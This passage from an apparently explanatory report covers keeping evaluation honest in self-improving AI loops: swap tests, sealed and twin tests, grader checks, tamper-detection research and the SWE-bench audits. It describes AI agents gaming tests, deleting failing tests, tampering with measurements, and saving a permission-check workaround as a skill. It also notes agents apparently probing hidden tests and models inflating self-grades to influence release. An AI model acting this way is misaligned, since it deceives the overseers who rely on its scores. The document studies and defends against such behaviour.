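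Chen and colleagues recommend a swap test, in which an early and a late improver start from identical copies of the same system with the same budget. An outside test then compares the systems they produce. Four of the 26 studies that claimed a better improver did this. In one of them, MetaRSI, the updated improver added 7.2 points and the original added 4.9. Another system, AIDE², showed no advantage. An agent it discovered finished at 0.780 and one designed by people finished at 0.782, after three runs each.

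Chen and colleagues did not count the transfer experiment in *Hyperagents* as a swap test, because it moved the task-solving part of the agent together with the improver. The November 2026 version of *Hyperagents* also reports a comparison that separates the two. On a new task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems, the original improver produced a median gain of 0.0 after 50 iterations. An improver from earlier runs, starting from the same task-solving agent, produced a gain of 0.62.

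This is good evidence that the later improver was more useful on that task, but the size of the gain is harder to interpret. The starting agent scored zero because its answers were in the wrong format, so part of the gain may have come from fixing the format. The two improvers also ran for the same number of iterations but did not necessarily use the same amount of compute.

### What remains untested at larger scale

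None of these experiments tests a protected loop on the scale of a frontier company's own research. Guo and colleagues used capable commercial models, but only to write small game-playing programs. Africa and Ting did change their models' weights, but the models had only 7 to 8 billion parameters. In *Hyperagents*, the underlying models stayed frozen and progress levelled off within a few hundred iterations.

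Measurement could be harder to protect in a frontier loop than in the Atari experiments. The system might train successors for months, while each hidden comparison in Breakout needed only some rounds of a video game. Testing a proposed training method could require a full training run, which would make repeated comparisons and swap tests very expensive. The system might also try to find out how a hidden test works, as OpenAI's agents apparently did during the Hugging Face attack. The Atari experiments did not test SEAL against an agent that was trying to reach the hidden cases.

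Separating self-grades from rewards may not be enough for a system that improves itself. Africa and Ting warn that a model that better understands its situation could inflate its grades to influence whether its developer releases it, even if the grades never affect its reward.

### Rules for the company's loop

The company can let its agent write tests and choose development cases, because these help the agent find bugs. People should control the gate tasks, the grader, the acceptance rule and the backups, and the agent should have no permission to change them.

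A SEAL-style rule would suit the company's 200 gate tasks better than the much stricter REUSE. If the rule rejects any version that scores more than 2 points below the current one, and two versions typically disagree on 10% of tasks, it would wrongly reject about 16% of equally good versions and accept about 11% of versions that are really 5 points worse. The company should therefore also compare each candidate with the best earlier version, and test the final version against the original on fresh tasks before release.

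Rollback has to cover everything the agent keeps between rounds. Gong and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that finds a way around a permission check, saves it as a reusable skill and applies it in later work. A model trained on that work could learn the workaround and keep it even after the skill is deleted. The company should save the agent's code, tests, memory and skills together after each accepted round, and record which later models learned from them. If it discovers a harmful change ten rounds later, it can restore the last sound version and retrain any model that learned from the versions in between.

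## Detecting a degraded measurement and replacing it

Even a carefully protected test can stop tracking real quality without anyone noticing, so the coding company needs to check its measurements. The table lists six checks in the order an evaluator would run them. The first, comparing gains, shows whether there may be a problem, and the next four help find the cause. The last uses results from real use, which arrive only after release.

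| Check | Bad result | What else could cause it | Reserved tasks used up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare gains on development and sealed tests | The development gain is much larger | Chance, or sealed tasks of a different kind | All the sealed tasks, if the company acts on the result |
| Score a newly written twin of the test | The score is lower on the twin | The twin is harder | None of the old tasks, but the twin wears out with use |
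| Rerun the improvement loop with shuffled feedback | The system improves almost as much as with real feedback | Most proposals help, whichever ones the loop keeps | None, if the company checks the results on spare development tasks |
| Insert cases with known answers | The grader accepts wrong work or rejects correct work | The known answer is wrong | None, if staff build the cases from development tasks |
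| Read a random sample of transcripts | Some passes rely on shortcuts | Unclear rules | Any sampled tasks that engineers see |
| Compare scores with results in real use | Scores rise but customers' results do not | Customers bring harder work | None |

Evaluators should first rerun the old version on the current machines, because a fault in the test software can also change a score. For example, in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) fixed several problems in its test software and checked its setup by reproducing a published score for GPT-5.4.

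### Is a gap of seven points real?

Suppose a new version gains 8 percentage points on the company's 700 development tasks but only 1 point on its 100 sealed tasks. On the development set, it passes 98 tasks that the old version failed and fails 42 that the old version passed. On the sealed set, those numbers are 10 and 9. If $d$ is the share of tasks on which the versions disagree, $\Delta$ the difference in their pass rates and $n$ the number of tasks, the standard error of each gain is

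$$\sqrt{\frac{d-\Delta^2}{n}}.$$

This is 1.7 points for the development gain and 4.4 for the sealed gain. The standard error of the gap between them is $\sqrt{1.7^2+4.4^2}$, or about 4.7 points. The table shows how the conclusion would change with more sealed tasks and the same proportions:

| Sealed tasks | Standard error of the gap | 95% confidence interval for the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.7 points | −2.1 to 16.1 points |
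| 200 | 3.5 points | 0.1 to 13.9 points |
| 1,000 | 2.2 points | 2.8 to 11.2 points |

With 100 sealed tasks, the company can't conclude that the gap is real, because chance alone would produce one at least this large about 13% of the time. It could if it found the same gap on 1,000 tasks. It would need about 550 tasks to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 7 points.

Some gap is normal because the company trains on its development tasks, so even a real gap wouldn't prove that anyone had cheated. The gain on the sealed tasks matters more. With 1,000 sealed tasks, that gain would lie between −1.7 and 3.7 points, so most of the eight points would not have carried over. If the engineers change their training in response, the company needs new sealed tasks.

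### Writing a twin test

A twin is a new set of tasks that matches the old one in content and difficulty. MaxxBench is an easier-to-build version that slightly changes the requirements or starting code of 89 existing coding tasks. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that frontier models scored 13.3 and 15.8 points lower on the modified tasks. If the two sets were unrelated, the standard error of each drop could be as high as 7.5 points, so chance could explain the smaller drop. Comparing each task with its own modified version reduces that error, but the changes may also have made the tasks harder.

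GSM1k was written to match the school mathematics test GSM8K in the share of people who could solve the problems, the number of steps and the size of the answers. *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) proposes the stricter standard that someone who reads only the text of a task should be unable to guess which set it came from. A company can check this by training a simple text classifier to separate the sets. Tasks written after a model's training cutoff usually fail the check, because their topics and vocabulary differ from those of older tasks.

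An older model that never saw the original test helps measure the difference in difficulty between that test and its twin. If the older model's score falls from 50% on the original to 46% on the twin, while the new model's falls from 70% to 55%, extra difficulty probably explains about 4 points of the new model's 15-point drop.

Test writers should also choose tasks without looking at the current model's answers. If they collect tasks that it failed, later versions will appear to improve, because some failures were bad luck. *The Frontier Must Grow* (2026) describes a model with 4 billion parameters that trained on problems it had proposed itself. The first round appeared to improve its score on the original exam. The researchers then wrote a fresh exam of 2,340 programs, chosen without regard to the starting model's answers. After the first round, accuracy fell by 37 points on the 194 programs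 that the starting model had answered correctly and rose by 4 points on the others. The net gain was only about 0.4 points, though later rounds produced gains on the fresh exam.

Researchers have also looked for signs of exposure inside models, with less success. Braun trained linear probes to distinguish possibly familiar tasks from new ones. The only statistically significant result had a p-value of 0.0075, which rose to 0.0745 once Braun accounted for the uncertainty in a correction. The method was inconclusive even on models that other researchers had deliberately contaminated.

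### Shuffling the feedback

In a shuffled-feedback control, the company reruns its improvement loop but randomly reassigns the scores among the candidates in each round, so the loop keeps candidates regardless of their merit. If the real loop gains 5 points on fresh tasks and the shuffled reruns gain 4 on average, only about 1 point came from choosing candidates by their scores. The rest came from extra training or from proposals that were mostly good anyway.

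One shuffled rerun is weak evidence, because results vary from run to run. If the feedback made no difference, the real loop would have a 1 in 20 chance of beating all 19 of 19 shuffled reruns. A company usually can't afford 19 reruns of a large training process, so it would have to run this check on a smaller model or a shorter loop. Each rerun must repeat every step that used the scores. In Braun's simulations, a statistical check that reused an already trained probe gave false alarms up to 9% of the time, compared with 2% for one that retrained the probe after each shuffle.

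A control that takes less work is to submit the same version 20 times under different names. If its score has a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs, the best of the 20 scores will be about 2.8 points above the average. This measures the luck in individual runs but not overfitting to the particular tasks.

### Checking the grader with people and known answers

Staff can test the grader by mixing in repairs whose quality they already know. These should include correct repairs written in an unusual way and wrong ones that pass the ordinary tests. If the grader rejects all of 50 wrong repairs, its true rate of accepting such repairs could still be as high as 6%. To rule out a rate above 1%, it would have to reject all of about 300.

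Monitors need known cases too, and METR's *MALT dataset of natural and prompted behaviors* (2025) could supply some. It contains 10,919 agent transcripts, and people reviewed 2,690 of them. In some transcripts, METR had told the model to misbehave, and those may be easier for a monitor to recognise than natural cases. METR withheld the transcripts for unpublished tasks, so those can still serve as a held-out set. The company should also include subtle cases. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026) found that language models had much more trouble detecting cheating that depends on the meaning of the task than cheating visible in the code's form. They did better when they saw more honest transcripts alongside the suspicious ones.

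Known cases test only for faults that somebody has thought of, so people also need to read randomly chosen transcripts. They should sample passes and failures separately, because overly strict tests cause failures while shortcuts and weak tests produce passes. If 1% of passes involve cheating, a random sample of 60 passes has only a 45% chance of including one that does. CAISI recommends storing the readers' decisions, which evaluators can then use to validate AI reviewers.

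After release, the company can compare test scores with the share of repairs that customers keep. It should randomly assign customers to the old or new version over the same period, because otherwise a change in their work could look like a change in quality. If customers keep about half of all repairs, detecting a two-percentage-point difference takes roughly 9,800 requests per version. Customers can keep a faulty repair without noticing the fault, so engineers should inspect some of the repairs later.

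### Detecting false agreement between measurements

Evaluators often use several measurements because a single one is easy to game. Measurement tampering means making all of them show success when the real outcome is bad. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) provides four datasets for studying how to detect it.

In the simplest dataset, short programs act on a vault that contains a diamond. Three sensors report the vault's shine, its hardness and whether its description mentions a diamond. In a *real positive*, all three report a diamond and it is there. In a *fake positive*, they all report one but it is gone, for example because the program left a hard rock in its place and overwrote the other two sensors. The detector's designers have a *trusted set* of simple examples, where the sensors are always right, and an *untrusted set* of complicated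 ones, where some reports are false. They have to separate real from fake positives in the untrusted set without any ground-truth labels for it.

Roger and colleagues started with a language model trained to predict the sensor readings, and tried several ways of turning it into a detector:

- *Probing for evidence of tampering*: a linear probe learns to distinguish trusted examples from untrusted ones in which the sensors disagree. Disagreement suggests that tampering only partly worked, so the probe may also recognise tampering that fooled every sensor.
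- *Dirtiness probing*: a probe learns to distinguish trusted from untrusted examples among those where every sensor reports success. Fake positives may look the least like trusted examples.
- *Probing after concept erasure*: the researchers remove the part of the model's internal activity that encodes "all sensors report success". They then train a probe on the trusted set, using what remains.
- *Exclusion fine-tuning*: the researchers leave some untrusted examples out when they train the model's overall prediction, so that it has less reason to associate signs of tampering with success.

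Four techniques beat simple baselines on the vault programs. Probing for evidence of tampering did best on a set of stories about an AI that might deceive its auditors, but it was far from perfect. On the dataset closest to the coding company's problem, where the task is to judge whether a function that passes its tests is correct, no technique clearly improved on the baselines. The researchers also constructed the fake positives instead of training a model to tamper, so the results don't show how well the detectors would work under optimisation pressure.

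Later work tried to detect unusual processing in general. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) trained two models to answer correctly for some named characters and to use a faulty rule for others. Their detectors learned the models' typical internal activity on easy, correctly answered questions and flagged large departures from it. The best detector had an average AUROC of 0.94 on Mistral but 0.79 on Llama, and no detector worked well across all models and tasks.

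Detection works much better when researchers have labelled examples of cheating. In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 173,561 coding runs from Qwen3-8B and trained detectors on the model's internal activity as it wrote code. Their best detector, which also used features of the finished files, distinguished cheating from honest runs on the same problem with an average AUROC of 0.997.

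The detectors' performance depended heavily on the training labels. An agent might delete one failing test but still fail another. If the labels count only successful cheating, the detector learns to treat this run as honest. On problems with editable tests, detectors trained that way had AUROCs between 0.133 and 0.650 for recognising attempts to cheat, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. Labelling every attempt as cheating raised the AUROCs to between 0.962 and 0.998.

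Jiang and colleagues also penalised flagged runs during reinforcement learning. The share of passing solutions that involved cheating fell from 82–91% to 1–5%, and the detector remained accurate. The experiment covers one small model on programming-contest problems. More importantly, the labels came from another language model and a set of hidden tests, so there was already a way to recognise the cheating. HACKTRACE doesn't solve the harder case that Roger and colleagues studied, in which nobody can recognise it.

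### The SWE-bench audits

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 tasks from 12 public Python projects. OpenAI created it in 2024 by having three experts review each of 1,699 tasks from an earlier benchmark. In the six months before February 2026, the best score rose from 74.9% to 80.9%. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company then stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

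OpenAI investigated faulty tests and training exposure separately. To find faulty tests, it selected the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 82 of the tasks (59.4%). In 49, the tests required a particular implementation, such as a function name that the task never mentioned. In 26, the tests checked for features missing from the description, and the other 7 had various faults. Because OpenAI picked tasks that a model often failed, 59.4% is not the error rate of the whole benchmark. The 82 tasks make up 16.4% of the benchmark, but the 362 unaudited tasks may include more faults, especially tests that accept wrong repairs.

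OpenAI looked for exposure by having GPT-5 question models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about each task for 15 turns. It published examples of what the models had memorised but not how many tasks each one had been exposed to, so outsiders can't calculate how much exposure raised the scores.

The two faults can also hide each other, because a model that remembers the original fix can pass a test so strict that it rejects other correct repairs. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the model recalled in its reasoning a parameter from a later release of the software. The tests required that parameter, but the task didn't mention it. Those 31 tasks are worth 6.2 points, slightly more than the best score rose in six months, although OpenAI didn't show that they caused the rise.

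Nobody could have found either fault by watching the score rise. Suppose a model passes none of the 82 faulty tasks and 374 of the other 418, for a score of 74.8%. The score would rise to 80.8% for a better model that passes 30 more of the 418, but also for a model that is no better at programming and remembers what 30 of the faulty tests require.

OpenAI recommended switching to the public part of SWE-Bench Pro, which Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025) had presented as "contamination-resistant". The next day, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* reported an audit of 100 random tasks. Many tests barely checked the requested feature, and one accepted only a wrong answer.

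*Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes OpenAI's later audit of all 731 public tasks. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks. AI agents investigated these, with a researcher making the final judgement, and found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the benchmark). Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task, and their reviews found 249 broken tasks (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken and withdrew its recommendation. The true share could be higher, because neither group reviewed the tasks that the filter had passed. The agents were also less likely than the engineers to notice weak tests, identifying them in 4.1% of the benchmark, compared with 9.4%.

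The best pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that passed only the sound tasks would score at most 70%. A model that scored 80.3% must therefore have passed at least about a third of the broken tasks, through weak tests, lucky guesses or memory. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* adds that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' version histories.

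### Choosing a response

If a monitor's scores have shifted but its $d'$ hasn't changed, the company can use the known cases to choose a new alarm threshold.

The company should repair a faulty grader and then use it to regrade saved outputs from both model versions, so that the change in grader doesn't distort the comparison. Staff should also review tasks that the model passed. If they correct only the tests it failed, they will raise its score but leave in place the tests that accept wrong answers.

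If the tasks have leaked, a better grader won't help, and the company has to replace the tasks. If only some have leaked, it can drop those from the scores of every version it compares.

Rolling back the system makes sense when a faulty measurement has led the company to accept a worse or unsafe version. Evidence that the new version tampers with tests would justify a rollback, but the seven-point gap in the earlier example doesn't, because nothing shows that the new version is worse than the old one. Gong and colleagues include traceability and recovery in their principles for governing self-improving systems. To apply these principles, the company needs a record of which measurements supported each promotion, so that it can find every decision that relied on a faulty one.

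The company should retire a test when repairing it would take more work than replacing it, or when it no longer separates the best systems. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026) measures the loss of separation by dividing the spread of the top five models' scores on the old test by their spread on the new one. If the top five models' scores span 2 points on the old test and 10 on the new one, the ratio is 0.2, and the new test separates them much better.

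### Overlapping the old and new tests

Progress can't be tracked from an old test to a new one unless some systems take both. Suppose three versions score 60%, 65% and 70% on the old test and 40%, 48% and 56% on the new one. One point on the old test then corresponds to 1.6 points on the new one. A later version that scores 64% on the new test would probably have scored about 75% on the old one.

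Real scores rarely line up this neatly. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* compares 34 models' scores on SWE-bench with their scores on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. The best-fitting line is

$$\text{GPQA}=0.513\times\text{SWE}+46.4,$$

with a correlation of 0.72. It predicts a GPQA score of about 87% for a model that scores 80% on SWE-bench, but it explains only about half of the variation between models. The company will get a closer match if its new test contains the same kinds of repair as the old one.

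The overlap should use versions from before any leak, because the conversion would otherwise carry any inflation in their old scores into later comparisons. A change in the relationship between two tests can also be a warning. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) uses such a shift to look for scores that became inflated after a benchmark's release.

The company should keep several old versions working and report both scores for at least one release. It can also carry 50 unexposed old tasks over into the new test. If the pass rate on those 50 later rises much faster than on the rest, they have probably leaked, and the company should remove them.
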